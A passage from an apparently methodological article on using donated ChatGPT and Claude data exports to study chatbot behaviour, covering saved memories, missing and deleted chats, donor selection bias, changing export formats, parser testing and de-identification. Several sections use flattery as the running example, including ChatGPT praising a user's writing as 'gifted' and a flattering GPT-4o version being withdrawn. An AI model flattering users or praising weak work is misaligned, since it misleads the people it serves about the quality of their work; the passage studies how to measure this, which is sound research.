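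In Dash and colleagues' study, GPT-4o labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition. The figure is rough, since its labels matched those of two human annotators in only 74% of cases on average. It is also surprisingly low, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which would include almost everything ChatGPT stores about an account holder. The model probably counted mostly names and other obvious identifiers.

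For research on model behaviour, the accuracy of the memories matters more. GPT-4o compared each memory with the donor's messages and earlier memories. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some memories received low ratings because they drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. It also did not see ChatGPT's replies, so it could not identify memories in which ChatGPT had recorded its own opinion of the user.

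### What the `bio` messages cannot show

A list of saves is not enough to establish what memory contained on a given day. Users can delete a memory in the settings, which leaves no message in any chat. The `bio` tool also handles deletions that users request in a chat, so some of the 2,050 entries may record a removal rather than a new fact. Deleting a chat removes its `bio` messages from later exports but does not delete the memory itself.

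Suppose an archive shows that ChatGPT saved 26 memories before 1 March 2026. The donor deleted six of them in the settings in February. ChatGPT had also saved four memories in chats that the donor later deleted, so the archive doesn't show them. On 1 March, ChatGPT therefore had 24 memories. The reconstruction includes 20 of these, lacks four, and wrongly includes the six deleted ones. Researchers can ask donors whether they ever deleted memories or chats to learn which of these errors to expect.

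The method also can't find memories that ChatGPT composes in the background or details it retrieves from old chats, because neither leaves a known message. This gap has grown since June 2026. To the best of Zaman and Hoque's knowledge, ChatGPT exports no longer contained memory entries by September 2026. They don't say whether this affects only new chats or whether old `bio` messages have disappeared too. A donor could settle this by comparing the same conversations in archives from before and after June. A fall in `bio` messages after June 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT remembers less.

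Donors can supply some of what the export lacks. Before a study begins, they can copy their custom instructions, ChatGPT's memory summary and any list of saved memories from the settings, and note which memory settings are on. OpenAI says the summary is incomplete. Some plans offer a version history for saved memories, which could show what ChatGPT remembered on an earlier date.

Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a more direct source for single replies, a feature released with GPT-5.5 Instant that shows what information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. It appears below the reply as "Sources" and can list a past chat, a saved memory or a custom instruction. A screenshot of it is good evidence that the listed items played a part, but weaker evidence that unlisted items did not, because OpenAI warns that Sources may not show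 every factor.

### Why did ChatGPT praise the writer?

Suppose a user starts a new chat on 12 May 2026, pastes the first page of a story and asks whether the opening works. ChatGPT answers, "You're a gifted writer, and it shows here." The model slug in the export is for GPT-5.5 Instant. Someone who read only this chat would probably record the reply as flattery by that model.

A search of the archive then finds a `bio` call from 20 January with the text "User is a gifted writer." Unless the donor had deleted this memory or turned memory off, ChatGPT probably had it as a fact about the user in May. Where the fact came from depends on the January chat:

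| What happened before the save | Likely explanation of the praise in May |
|---|---|
| The user wrote, "My tutor says I'm a gifted writer" | ChatGPT repeated what the user had told it |
| The user wrote, "Remember that I'm a gifted writer" | ChatGPT followed a request |
| The user shared a story, and ChatGPT called them gifted and saved this | ChatGPT repeated its own earlier praise |

In the third case, the judgement that the user is gifted came from whichever model answered in January, perhaps GPT-5.2 Instant, so it would be wrong to attribute it to GPT-5.5 Instant. One compliment saved in January can also reappear in dozens of later chats, so a researcher who counts each appearance as a separate case of flattery could overcount.

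The memory only partly excuses the newer model's reply. A memory that a user is gifted doesn't require ChatGPT to mention it or to overlook a weak page. If raters who see only the story find the opening poor, the reply is still flattering. The researcher can then claim that ChatGPT praised weak work when its memory described the user as gifted, but not that GPT-5.5 Instant would have done so without the memory.

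If the archive contains no such memory, the model becomes a more likely cause. But the background process could also have drawn the same conclusion from the user's chats, or the memory could have come from a chat the user has since deleted.

In the same case with Claude, what the export shows depends on when the memory last changed. Suppose the praise dates from 12 October 2026 and the donor exports their data in late November. If a topic file with the words "gifted writer" last changed on 4 September, the words were already there in October. If it last changed on 3 November, Claude may have added them after the reply, possibly because of that chat. The older summary has no documented time of its own, so it would show only that Claude's memory described the donor as gifted when they requested the archive.

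## Estimating which conversations are missing

An undamaged archive can still lack the conversations that matter most to a study. The provider never saved some of them, and the user deleted others. Some belong to a work account that the user cannot export, or exist only on the user's computer. Some donors hold chats back, and many people decline to donate. *How People Use ChatGPT* calls the export a complete history, while *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), based on the exports of 36 undergraduates, more carefully calls it the whole of a student's recorded history.

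No published description of either export mentions a list of missing chats, so researchers have to estimate what is missing from the providers' rules, traces in the files and donors' answers. The table gives the providers' rules. The rules on who can export come from OpenAI's help page of 2 December 2026, its Edu page of October 2026 and Anthropic's pages of November 2026. The pages on temporary chats and retention have no fixed date, so it is worth saving copies when collecting archives.

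| Chat or account | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Archived chats | Stay in the account, so the export should include them | Not mentioned in Anthropic's pages on exports and retention |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Not in the history unless the user saves them | Not in the history, and the user cannot save them |
| Deleted chats | Leave the account at once | Leave the history at once |
| Logged-out use | No export | No rule stated |
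| Personal plans | Free, Go, Plus and Pro users can export | Free, Pro, Max and Ultra users can export |
| Company plans | No self-service export for Business, Enterprise or Healthcare | Team and Enterprise members can export only if an owner allows it |
| University plans | Edu export is off by default | No separate rule stated |
| Coding and desktop agents | Some Codex data | Claude Code and Cowork sessions are on the user's computer |

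### Temporary and logged-out chats

OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days by default, according to *Use incognito chats*. Neither company states whether a personal export requested within those 30 days includes these chats. It probably doesn't, but a researcher can check by typing a code word in a temporary chat, exporting the next day and searching the export for that word.

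If a user saves a temporary ChatGPT chat, it becomes a regular one and should appear in later exports, but no documented field marks it as formerly temporary. Researchers could therefore misjudge what the model had been told, because the user may have started the chat without memory or custom instructions.

Claude's incognito chats do not appear in a member's history, but on Team and Enterprise plans, the export an owner can make for the whole organisation includes them. The owner's archive therefore covers more than the members' archives, and incognito chats may explain a difference between them.

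OpenAI does not offer the export to people who are logged out. A donor who often uses ChatGPT without signing in may have a small archive despite heavy use.

### Deleted chats and expired files

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describe nearly the same procedure. A deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal obligations. These exceptions don't help researchers. When a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to retain deleted chats for a lawsuit by The New York Times, the chats still disappeared from users' accounts.

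Archiving a ChatGPT conversation only hides it from the sidebar. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* recommends the export for checking which chats are still stored, which implies that it includes archived chats. The same page describes a command that deletes all chats at once, including those in projects. If a donor used that command in 2025, their export will begin abruptly, perhaps years after they opened the account.

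Organisations can also set a retention period, after which the service deletes chats. The minimum for Claude Enterprise is 30 days. Chats in a project follow the project's retention period, while the period for other chats depends on their last activity. Later Claude exports don't include anything deleted this way.

A deletion rule based on last activity can create a false trend. With a 90-day retention period and an export on 1 December, a single question from July is gone, but a conversation that began in July and continued into October is still there. All the July messages in the archive then come from long-running conversations. If Claude flatters more in long conversations, it will appear to flatter more in July than in November even if the model never changed.

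In ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, some temporary files expire after 48 hours while the chat remains. But a file saved to ChatGPT's Library remains after the user deletes the chat. OpenAI does not document whether the export includes such files. If the export does include them, a file that no message refers to may be left over from a deleted chat.

### Work accounts, second accounts and other tools

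A ChatGPT Edu user can export only if the workspace's settings allow it for everyone or for that user's role. A university could allow exports for staff but not students, so researchers planning a campus study should ask which roles have permission before recruiting. OpenAI doesn't allow exports from workspaces with a data-residency setting, which fixes the region where data is stored.

People who move a personal ChatGPT workspace into a company's can lose their older chats too. Once the personal workspace is gone, they may be unable to export from it or open the download link from an earlier export. Someone who moved in May might have no chats to donate from before or after the move.

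According to an earlier version of Anthropic's export page, only the Primary Owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan could export data. By 27 November 2026, members could also export their own chats if an owner had turned this on. The setting is off by default, and organisations set up for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, can't turn it on. A Primary Owner's export still includes everyone's data, so researchers should screen for Primary Owners to avoid receiving the chats of colleagues who never agreed to take part.

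Each personal export covers one account. A donor may have a private and a work Claude account under the same email address, so researchers need to ask donors about other accounts rather than rely on the address.

Coding tools make the two products harder to compare. Anthropic's import instructions treat chats from Claude's website separately from those in Claude Code and Cowork, its coding and desktop agents, whose sessions are stored on the user's computer. ChatGPT's archive has a section for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A programmer who uses Claude Code and Codex equally could therefore appear to use mostly Codex. API use is also missing from the chat history, and Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days.

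In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 312 of 408 donors (76.5%) used at least one chatbot besides ChatGPT more than once a month. This matters for research on ChatGPT's behaviour only if donors take certain subjects to those other chatbots. If people have their romantic conversations on a companion app, for instance, their ChatGPT archives can't show how ChatGPT would have handled those conversations.

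### Who donates and who does not

*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate their data, but only a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of the whole group. People who trusted researchers were more likely to be willing and to succeed. The paper also cites a comparison of four social media platforms, in which donation rates and the kinds of people who donated differed by platform. The ways donors differ from other users may likewise not be the same for ChatGPT and Claude.

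The ChatGPT study with 408 donors had a similar success rate. It recruited participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, to find out how often they use ChatGPT to answer studies there. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 (27%) donated their chats. Months later, the researchers asked these donors for their Prolific submission records. They received 425, of which 408 had usable data.

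The 425 people who shared these records had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who did not. Their median numbers of conversations a day were 0.252 and 0.259 respectively, and both groups had a median of 1.18 user messages a day. This suggests that the request for submission records did not strongly favour heavier or lighter users. The earlier request for chats may have done so, since 2,117 of the 2,884 people dropped out at that point and the paper does not compare them with the donors. People who use ChatGPT equally often may also use it for different subjects.

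Missing chats can affect results even for people who donate their data. In this study, ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of 712,930 submissions, counting only those made between a worker's first and last visible ChatGPT messages. If a worker used a temporary chat for a submission in that period, or deleted the chat afterwards, the submission was counted as done without ChatGPT. Workers who broke a study's rules had a reason to do either, so the true figure could be higher.

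Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have better data on who donates chats, though from another product, in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and offered $20 for chat histories. Only 237 (21%) donated. Donors chose which chats to share and could redact them, so there is also selection within each history.

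Because everyone had completed the survey, the team could compare donors with non-donors. People were more likely to donate if they had used the service longer, were single or disclosed more about themselves to chatbots, and less likely if they reported higher well-being. Each extra unit on the self-disclosure measure was associated with about 46% higher odds of donating. The paper's text describes donors as more intensive chatbot users, but its regression table and the table's caption show the opposite.

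The link between self-disclosure and donation is surprising if you expect people with private chats not to donate, but it concerns people rather than individual conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot a great deal may be happy to donate most of their conversations and still leave out the most distressing ones.

### What a Heckman correction can repair

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for these differences with a Heckman model, which has two equations. One estimates each person's chance of donating from characteristics known for everyone. The other estimates the outcome among donors, here well-being, and includes an extra term for selection:

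expected well-being of a donor = *xβ* + *ρσλ*(*zγ*)

Here *xβ* is the ordinary regression, *zγ* is the person's predicted tendency to donate, and *λ* is larger for people who were unlikely to donate. *ρ* is the correlation between unobserved reasons for donating and unobserved influences on well-being, and *σ* is the spread of those influences. If *ρ* is zero, the extra term disappears.

The model works best when some characteristic affects donation but not the outcome, such as a randomly assigned payment. The published equation for donation uses only length of use, gender, age and relationship status. All four also appear in the equation for well-being, so the correction depends heavily on the assumption that the unobserved influences follow a normal distribution. The donation equation also leaves out self-disclosure and intensity, which were among the strongest predictors of donation.

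Even a perfect version of the method would correct only for who donated and could not recover the chats that donors left out. Researchers who want to use it in a ChatGPT study could offer randomly chosen people different payments, within what an ethics board allows, and ask everyone the same questions before requesting their archives.

### Which conversations are likeliest to be missing

It is reasonable to expect that sensitive, embarrassing and work-related chats are the likeliest to be missing. The evidence for this is uneven:

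| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Donated archives lack chats from many company accounts | Follows from the providers' rules, but the share is unknown |
| Some people use temporary chats or deletion for privacy | Four students in one small study |
| People remove sensitive chats more often than others | Conjecture |
| People who disclose more are less likely to donate | Contradicted by the Character.AI study |
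| Chatbots behave worse in the missing chats | Conjecture |

In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), three students mentioned temporary chats and two mentioned removing chat histories. One student mentioned both, so there were four in total. This is enough to show that people do these things, but not to estimate how often.

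The bias can also run the other way. People may use temporary chats for trivial questions they don't want cluttering their history. Claude's incognito chats don't use memory, and ChatGPT's temporary chats can run without it. If ChatGPT praises a user because it has stored a memory that they are gifted, the chats without memory will probably contain less of this praise than the archive does. Researchers should therefore judge the likely direction of the bias separately for each behaviour.

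### How far missing chats can change a rate

Take a user with 100 chats, of which 80 are in the archive and 20 were temporary. The chatbot flatters in 10% of the archived chats and 30% of the temporary ones. That makes 8 + 6 = 14 chats with flattery, so the true rate is 14%, but the archive shows 10%. In general, if *m* is the share of chats that is missing, *p* the rate in the archive and *q* the rate in the missing chats:

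true rate = (1 − *m*) × *p* + *m* × *q*

The error is *m* × (*q* − *p*), so missing chats do no harm to the rate if they resemble the rest. Researchers usually know *p* but neither *m* nor *q*. The table shows the true rate for an observed rate of 10% under different assumptions:

| Share missing | No flattery in missing chats | Flattery in 30% | Flattery in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 11% | 14.5% |
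| 20% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| 40% | 6% | 18% | 46% |
| 60% | 4% | 22% | 64% |

As with discarded branches, the outer columns are bounds that need no assumption about the missing chats. If there were no limit on the share of chats missing, these bounds would widen to nearly 0% and 100%. It would then be more useful to calculate what share would have to be missing to overturn a conclusion. If 30% of the missing chats contained flattery, half of all chats would have to be missing to overturn the claim that the chatbot flatters in fewer than 20% of chats. If all the missing chats contained flattery, 11% would be enough.

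The same limits show why researchers can't easily generalise from donors to all users. If 27% of eligible people donate, donors and non-donors use the chatbot equally, and the rate among donors is 10%, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 2.7% to 75.7%.

Missing conversations distort claims about change less when the gap is stable than when it begins partway through the period studied. If the user above had kept all 100 chats in the first half of the year and started using temporary chats in the second half, the observed rate would fall from 14% to 10% even though the chatbot had not changed.

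The missing share also has to be in the same unit as the rate. If the 80 archived chats have 20 replies each and the 20 temporary ones have two, the temporary chats make up 20% of chats but only 2.4% of replies.

### Checking an archive for missing chats

**Gaps in dates.** A long pause may mean that the donor deleted chats, used another account or went on holiday. Short pauses are weaker evidence because they often happen by chance. Someone who starts conversations at random at the median rate among the 425 Prolific workers, 0.252 a day, has about a 3% chance of starting none in a given fortnight, so one or two of the 52 fortnights in two years would be empty by chance. Comparing the date of the first message with the date the donor remembers opening the account can reveal a mass deletion, but deleting single chats leaves no visible gap.

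Records of ratings and shared links can point to deleted chats as well as missing files. If no file is missing, but four of the 40 conversations that the ratings refer to are absent, the user has probably deleted about 10% of the rated conversations. If none are absent, the user may still have deleted some, since the records may disappear with the chat. The study also has to request these files. Dash and colleagues list both among the data that ChatGPT provided, but for the same collection of histories, Karnam and colleagues required only the conversations and made other data optional.

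**Comparing two exports made months apart** is the only one of these checks that can recover conversations people delete. Suppose a donor's March export has 400 conversations, and the complete September export has only 380 of them. The donor deleted 20, or 5%, but the March file still has their text. If raters find flattery in five of the 20 deleted conversations and 38 of the 380 kept ones, the rates are 25% and 10%. The 25% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%, but it replaces a guess about *q* with data. The comparison misses temporary chats and any chat the donor both started and deleted between the exports. Donors may have deleted a chat because they no longer want anyone to read it, so the consent form should ask in advance whether researchers may use deleted chats.

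**A short questionnaire.** Donors can answer these questions in a few minutes:

1. Have you ever deleted chats? Roughly how many in the past year, and did you ever delete all of them?
2. Of your last ten chats, how many were temporary, incognito or logged out?
3. What do you mainly use such chats for: work, health, relationships, quick questions or something else?
4. Do you have other accounts, including through work or a university?
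5. Which coding tools and other chatbots do you use at least once a month?
6. Did you remove anything before sending us the archive?

Researchers should ask donors about missing chats after the upload, since asking earlier might prompt some donors to delete chats. If a donor reports that two in ten chats were temporary, the 20% row of the table applies. Donors may not remember the share precisely, so researchers should also try the neighbouring rows or ask a few donors to keep a tally for two weeks.

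People who decline to share their export should get a shorter questionnaire that asks why. Conversations missing because someone couldn't find the export button differ from those missing because someone didn't want a stranger to read about their divorce.

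## Putting both formats into one table and keeping up with changes

To study ChatGPT and Claude together, a researcher has to combine two file formats in one set of tables. The formats also change. ChatGPT's format changed at least three times in the first half of 2026, and a program written for an older version can drop messages without warning.

### One row per message

Several programs already convert both formats into one, but they are designed for reading or searching old chats and lose details that research needs. *Chat Import Schema* cuts off each message after 2,000 characters. Portable AI Memory turns Claude's `thinking` parts into ordinary text and marks the whole message as a thought, even though it may also contain the answer. The example in HAEVN's *Data Formats* groups all replies under the request they answer, which works for regenerated replies, but it has no field for the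 model.

For research, a `messages` table with one row per message works better, with linked tables for conversations, content parts, files and ratings.

| Common table and column | ChatGPT | Claude | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversations: `conversation_id` | `id` | `uuid` | None |
| conversations: `title` | `title` | `name` | None |
| conversations: `selected_node` | `current_node` | None documented | None |
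| conversations: `default_model` | `default_model_slug` | None documented | None |
| messages: `node_id` | `id` of the node | Not applicable | None |
| messages: `message_id` | `id` inside the message | `uuid` | None |
| messages: `parent_id` | `parent` | None documented | Do not guess from the order |
| messages: `position` | Steps from the root | Place in `chat_messages` | Count from 0 |
| messages: `role` | `author.role` | `sender` | `human` becomes `user`, or `tool` if the entry has only tool results |
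| messages: `created_at` | `create_time`, in Unix seconds | `created_at`, as ISO text | ISO text in UTC |
| messages: `model_label` | `metadata.model_slug` | None documented | Copy unchanged |
| messages: `hidden` | `weight` of 0.0 or the visibility flag | None documented | Yes or no |
| parts | `content_type` and `parts` | `content`, or `text` if there are no parts | One row per part, in order |
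| files | `asset_pointer` and `metadata.attachments` | `attachments` and `files` | One row per file |
| ratings | `message_feedback.json` | None documented | One row per rating |

The table needs separate columns for ChatGPT's node and message identifiers because the two can differ. In the sample record published by LLM Conversations Viewer, the node `node-id-1` holds the message `msg-id-1`. The `parent` field refers to nodes, so a program that looks for parents among the message identifiers would find none.

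The Unix time 1772530200.5 becomes `2026-03-03T09:30:00.500Z`. The original value is worth keeping in a second column because conversion errors are common. JavaScript's date function, for example, takes milliseconds, so it would date this message to 21 January 1970.

Row counts are not comparable between the two products. The same web search takes three rows for ChatGPT and one for Claude, because Claude's format keeps the call, the result and the answer in one message. Researchers can count answers instead by adding a `reply_id` column with the same value in every row of an answer.

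### Why a blank needs a reason

An empty cell can mean several things, so every column that can be empty needs a companion column for the reason:

| Reason | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `provider` | No known export from this provider records it | The model behind a Claude reply |
| `version` | Other versions of the provider's export record it | Reasoning in some ChatGPT archives from June 2026 |
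| `removed` | The researcher deleted it | The donor's email address |
| `empty` | The field exists but has no value | The title of an untitled Claude chat |

Portable AI Memory's format leaves `parent_id` blank for all Claude messages because it treats the conversations as linear. In a ChatGPT conversation, a blank parent marks the root. A program that uses blank parents to find where conversations start would count every Claude message as a new conversation. The program can tell the two cases apart if the reason `provider` is recorded next to the blank.

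It is sometimes hard to choose between `version` and `empty`. *ChatKeeper 2026.06.001-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026), by Martian Software, the developer of a conversion program, reports that a field in ChatGPT's export had become null and was causing errors. A single null value is little evidence of a format change, but if a field is null throughout an archive and was usually filled in the same donor's earlier one, the format has probably changed. Researchers should therefore calculate how often each field is filled in each archive before assigning reasons.

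A blank's recorded reason of `provider` can also turn out to be wrong. If a future Claude export names the model, the reason for the missing model names in older archives should change from `provider` to `version`.

### When a blank becomes a false "no"

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 replies from each product and wants to know how often users object to them by regenerating the reply, giving it a thumbs-down or sending a critical message. Suppose also that users of both products behave the same way, nobody objects twice to the same reply, and the Claude archives contain only the visible path.

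| Objection | What users did, per product | Found in the ChatGPT archives | Found in the Claude archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | 50 | 50 | Not recorded |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 10 | Not recorded |
| Critical message | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Total if blanks count as "no" | 130 | 130 | 70 |

Only critical messages are in both sets of archives, and comparing those alone correctly gives an objection rate of 7% for each product. Counting every recorded objection instead gives 13% for ChatGPT and 7% for Claude, so Claude's users seem to object about half as often. The mistake is easy to overlook because Claude's total is plausible, whereas a rate of zero would have made the researcher suspicious.

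The same error can misrepresent either product. *Chat Import Schema* has a `has_tool_calls` column only for Claude and a `has_tool_results` column only for ChatGPT. A researcher who fills the blanks with "no" would wrongly record that ChatGPT never calls tools and that Claude never receives tool results.

### How the formats have changed

OpenAI's help pages describe the export's layout but don't date changes to it, so the dates come mostly from people whose programs stopped working when the layout changed. The most detailed record is by Marty, who develops the conversion program ChatKeeper. Martian Software's *All ChatKeeper Releases* lists 18 releases from September 2024 to June 2026 and mentions a new export format in the entries for three of them, all from 2026.

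Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.02.048-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026) added support for numbered conversation files. Its *ChatKeeper 2026.06.003-adventure (Adventure Build)* (2026) has notes on two later changes. superkikim's *Nexus AI Chat Importer* describes large ChatGPT exports that come in several ZIP files.

| Date | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between March and September 2025 | ChatGPT: folders for conversations and audio disappear, and their files end in `.dat` | A forum user compared two of their own archives |
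| Mid-February 2026 | ChatGPT: numbered files such as `conversations-000.json` appear beside the older single `conversations.json` layout | Marty's forum post; Martian Software, 26 February |
| Late May 2026 | ChatGPT: messages have a new internal structure, and citations seem to have changed | Martian Software, 4 June; Martian Software, 25 June |
| By June 2026 | ChatGPT: conversations are in `personal/conversations/` | Epoch AI's upload page |
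| June 2026 | ChatGPT: some archives lack reasoning, generated images and replies to image requests | Martian Software, 25 June and 12 July |
| Between 2 September and 17 November 2026 | ChatGPT: `index.html` replaces `chat.html` | An archive in *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*; OpenAI's help page |
| By November 2026 | ChatGPT: large exports can come as several `part-*.zip` files | superkikim |
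| Between January 2024 and February 2026 | Claude: messages gain a list of typed parts | A sample by LLM Conversations Viewer without parts; an export with parts that Portable AI Memory checked |
| Mid-2026 | Claude: topic files begin to replace the memory summary | MemoryPlugin, November 2026 |
| By November 2026 | Claude: large exports come in several ZIP files | MemoryPlugin and Anthropic |

The mid-February date is less certain than some of the others because both sources for it are by the same developer. However, Portable AI Memory's description from that month still has the single file, which fits a change around then. In November 2026, OpenAI was still telling users to look for the single file, `conversations.json`, and mentioned numbered files only for larger exports, so a researcher can't date an archive by the name of its conversation file.

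The 2025 change may not have been permanent or may not have reached every account, because *ChatGPT Export Format* describes folders for individual conversations again in early 2026. For Claude, the January 2024 date comes from a short sample that may leave out fields. Claude's history is probably shorter because fewer people have written about its exports, not because the format is more stable.

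The June 2026 change matters most because it removed content. Marty found the gaps in his own exports and in at least one other user's, and reported them to OpenAI as a bug. In October, Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 2026.03.046* (2026) still carried a notice that some exports lacked images and entire turns. In such an archive, a user's request for a picture appears with no reply, so a rater might think ChatGPT had ignored it.

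Whether a change like this one affects an archive depends on when the donor requested it, not when they wrote the messages. An archive requested in April 2026 could therefore include the reasoning messages from a 2024 chat, while one requested in July could omit them. If some donors export before the change and others after it, ChatGPT will seem to reason less in the later archives, even in chats from the same week. Every study should record the date of each request and check whether results differ between donors who exported before and after a known change.

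The corpus behind *How People Use ChatGPT* shows how such a change could affect one group more than others. It contains 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, collected between December 2025 and February 2026. Only the Indian histories continue past December, so the switch to numbered files in mid-February would have affected mainly Indian archives. A program that read only the first numbered file would have shortened the histories of heavy users in India, which would have looked like a difference between countries. The published averages give no sign of this, since Indian donors had 160 conversations each, compared with 162 for the whole sample.

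### Checking the program that reads the files

A parser is a program that reads an archive and fills the tables. Keeping the raw archive is the first safeguard against parser errors, because a later export may contain less. Marty advises ChatKeeper's users to keep their older exports for this reason.

The parser should recognise a format by its structure, since file names and folders change. LLM Conversations Viewer identifies ChatGPT conversations by the fields `mapping` and `current_node`, and Claude conversations by `chat_messages` and `uuid`. The ChatGPT rule is slightly too strict, because it would reject a conversation that lacks `current_node` even though a parser can still read it. Checking for `mapping` alone avoids this.

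The parser can look for format changes by listing every field name, content type and tool name in an archive and comparing the list with those from earlier archives. An unfamiliar name suggests that the format has changed. A missing name is weaker evidence, because a donor who never asked for a picture will have no image records. The parser should also store the original record beside each converted row, so that fields it doesn't recognise remain available.

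Every table needs the version number of the parser that produced it. Martian Software's *ChatKeeper 1.3.0* (2025) fixed an error in citations, but the program normally skips chats that the user has not continued since the last export. Users had to force it to convert those chats again to avoid mixing correct and faulty citations in their collection. After each change to a parser, researchers should convert all the raw archives again.

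The citation error came from a difference between the programming languages Python and Java. Python counts an emoji as one character, while Java usually counts it as two. If a file stores the position of a citation as a number of characters, each earlier emoji can shift the citation by one. A small invented archive with an emoji in the right place would have revealed the problem. Other invented conversations can test for other errors:

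| Test conversation | Correct result | Existing design that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| An emoji before a citation | The link is on the right words | ChatKeeper before version 1.3.0 |
| Two branches and no `current_node` | The branches stay separate | The script in *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, which sorts all the messages by time in this case |
| A reply of 2,500 characters | The full text | *Chat Import Schema* |
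| A Claude reply with reasoning and an answer | Only the reasoning has the label "reasoning" | Portable AI Memory's mapping |

Researchers need at least one test archive for each version of each format, and should run all the tests whenever they change the parser. The test archives contain no donor's words, so researchers can publish them with the code.

### Comparing two exports of one account

Repeated exports can show whether old messages have changed. Suppose a donor's March archive has 5,000 messages, and 130 of them are missing from the July archive. Forty of the missing messages are from two conversations that no longer appear at all, so the donor probably deleted those conversations. The other 90 are from conversations that are still there. If most of them are reasoning messages or generated images, a change in the export is the likely reason.

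The researcher can then compare the 4,870 messages in both archives. If the text of an old reply differs, at least one archive does not show what the user originally read. If the model labels differ, OpenAI must have rewritten them, and they would be poor evidence of which model answered. The comparison can also show whether `default_model_slug` keeps the name of a model after OpenAI retires it.

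The comparison should use the converted values instead of the raw records, because a restructuring like the one in May 2026 can alter thousands of records without changing a word of the conversation. Programs for personal use may also hide changes. For example, superkikim's program normally adds only the new messages when someone imports a newer export, and leaves the existing notes as they are.

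Researchers can watch for format changes without relying on donors by keeping a test account with a few branches, pictures, searches and ratings, exporting it every month, and comparing each archive with the previous one.

### Removing identities without breaking the data

Published descriptions of the four-country corpus differ on how the researchers removed personal details. *How People Use ChatGPT* describes a script in the donor's browser that removes names, email addresses and the account profile before the upload. Zaman and Hoque, who use the same corpus, describe an automatic process that starts when the archive arrives and replaces personal details in the messages with tokens such as `[PERSON]` and `[LOCATION]`. These may be two stages of one procedure.

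Cleaning in the browser protects donors better, because the researchers never receive the details that the script removes. But it also leaves them without a raw archive, so they cannot restore a useful field that the script deletes by mistake. To allow for this, they can ask donors to keep their original ZIP until the study ends. The script can also record a checksum of the original, its own version and the number of replacements it made.

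Zaman and Hoque could still group the cleaned messages by conversation, sort them by time and link memory entries to the user messages before them. A study of model behaviour has to preserve these links and several other details:

| Data | What to do | What would otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of messages, parents, conversations and files | Replace each with the same code in every table and every later export | Branches fall apart, and ratings lose their conversations |
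| Times | Shift all of a donor's times by the same amount | Intervals change, and a rating may come before its reply |
| Model labels, roles, content types and tool names | Leave unchanged | Researchers can't separate models, or answers from tool results |
| Subscription | Copy it before deleting the profile | It is harder to tell which models the donor could use |
| Names in messages | Use one token per person, such as `[PERSON_1]` | Raters can't tell whom the chatbot is praising |
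| Email address, phone number and account identifier | Delete and give the reason `removed` | The donor remains identifiable |

Deleting the profile file does not remove every identifying detail from an export. In a Claude archive, every conversation repeats the account's identifier in `account.uuid`, and some ChatGPT archives have the user's identifier in a folder name. The converter that accompanies *ChatGPT Export Format* removes the email address, phone number and birth year by default, but the documentation does not mention searching the messages for such details.

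The parser should attach citations to the right words before names are replaced. Replacing "Sam" with `[PERSON_1]` makes the text longer, so a citation stored by its position can end up pointing to the wrong words.

Shifting the dates can also obscure which model wrote a reply. If a researcher moves all of a donor's messages forward by 40 days, a reply from 26 April 2025 appears to date from 5 June, and so seems to come from a later version of GPT-4o than the flattering one OpenAI withdrew. The researcher should work out the possible models from the true dates and store the result before shifting them.

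This partly defeats the purpose of shifting the dates, because a label such as "GPT-4o, 26–27 April 2025" reveals them. For studies of short-lived versions, it may be better to keep the true dates and restrict who can see them.

The public release of the four-country corpus is more cautious. For each conversation, it gives the topic, purpose, type of request, language and month, and the donor's age, gender and country. Outsiders can use these labels to check the paper's findings about how people use ChatGPT. But they don't include the model, and a month is too long to isolate a version that lasted only a few days. To study the models' behaviour, researchers would have to apply for access to part of the conversation text and ask whether it comes with model labels and exact times.

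## Testing whether a change in behaviour came from the model

Once replies have dates and model labels, a researcher can plot a behaviour by month and see whether it rises when a new model arrives. A rise doesn't show that the model caused it, because ChatGPT's instructions, features and users may have changed in the same months. One published finding about the suggestions ChatGPT makes at the end of its replies shows how to test these explanations and where the export stops being useful.

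### How often users followed ChatGPT's suggestions

Karnam and colleagues built the InVivoGPT dataset from the donated ChatGPT histories of 300 Prolific users who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They paid donors $5 for their conversations and extra for a survey and other files. About 63% of the donors were under 35, and 30% had a Plus subscription. The dataset has 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns, from December 2022 to January 2026. The analysis covers only January 2023 to October 2025, because too few donors were active outside those months, which leaves about 135,000 conversations and 756,000 turns.

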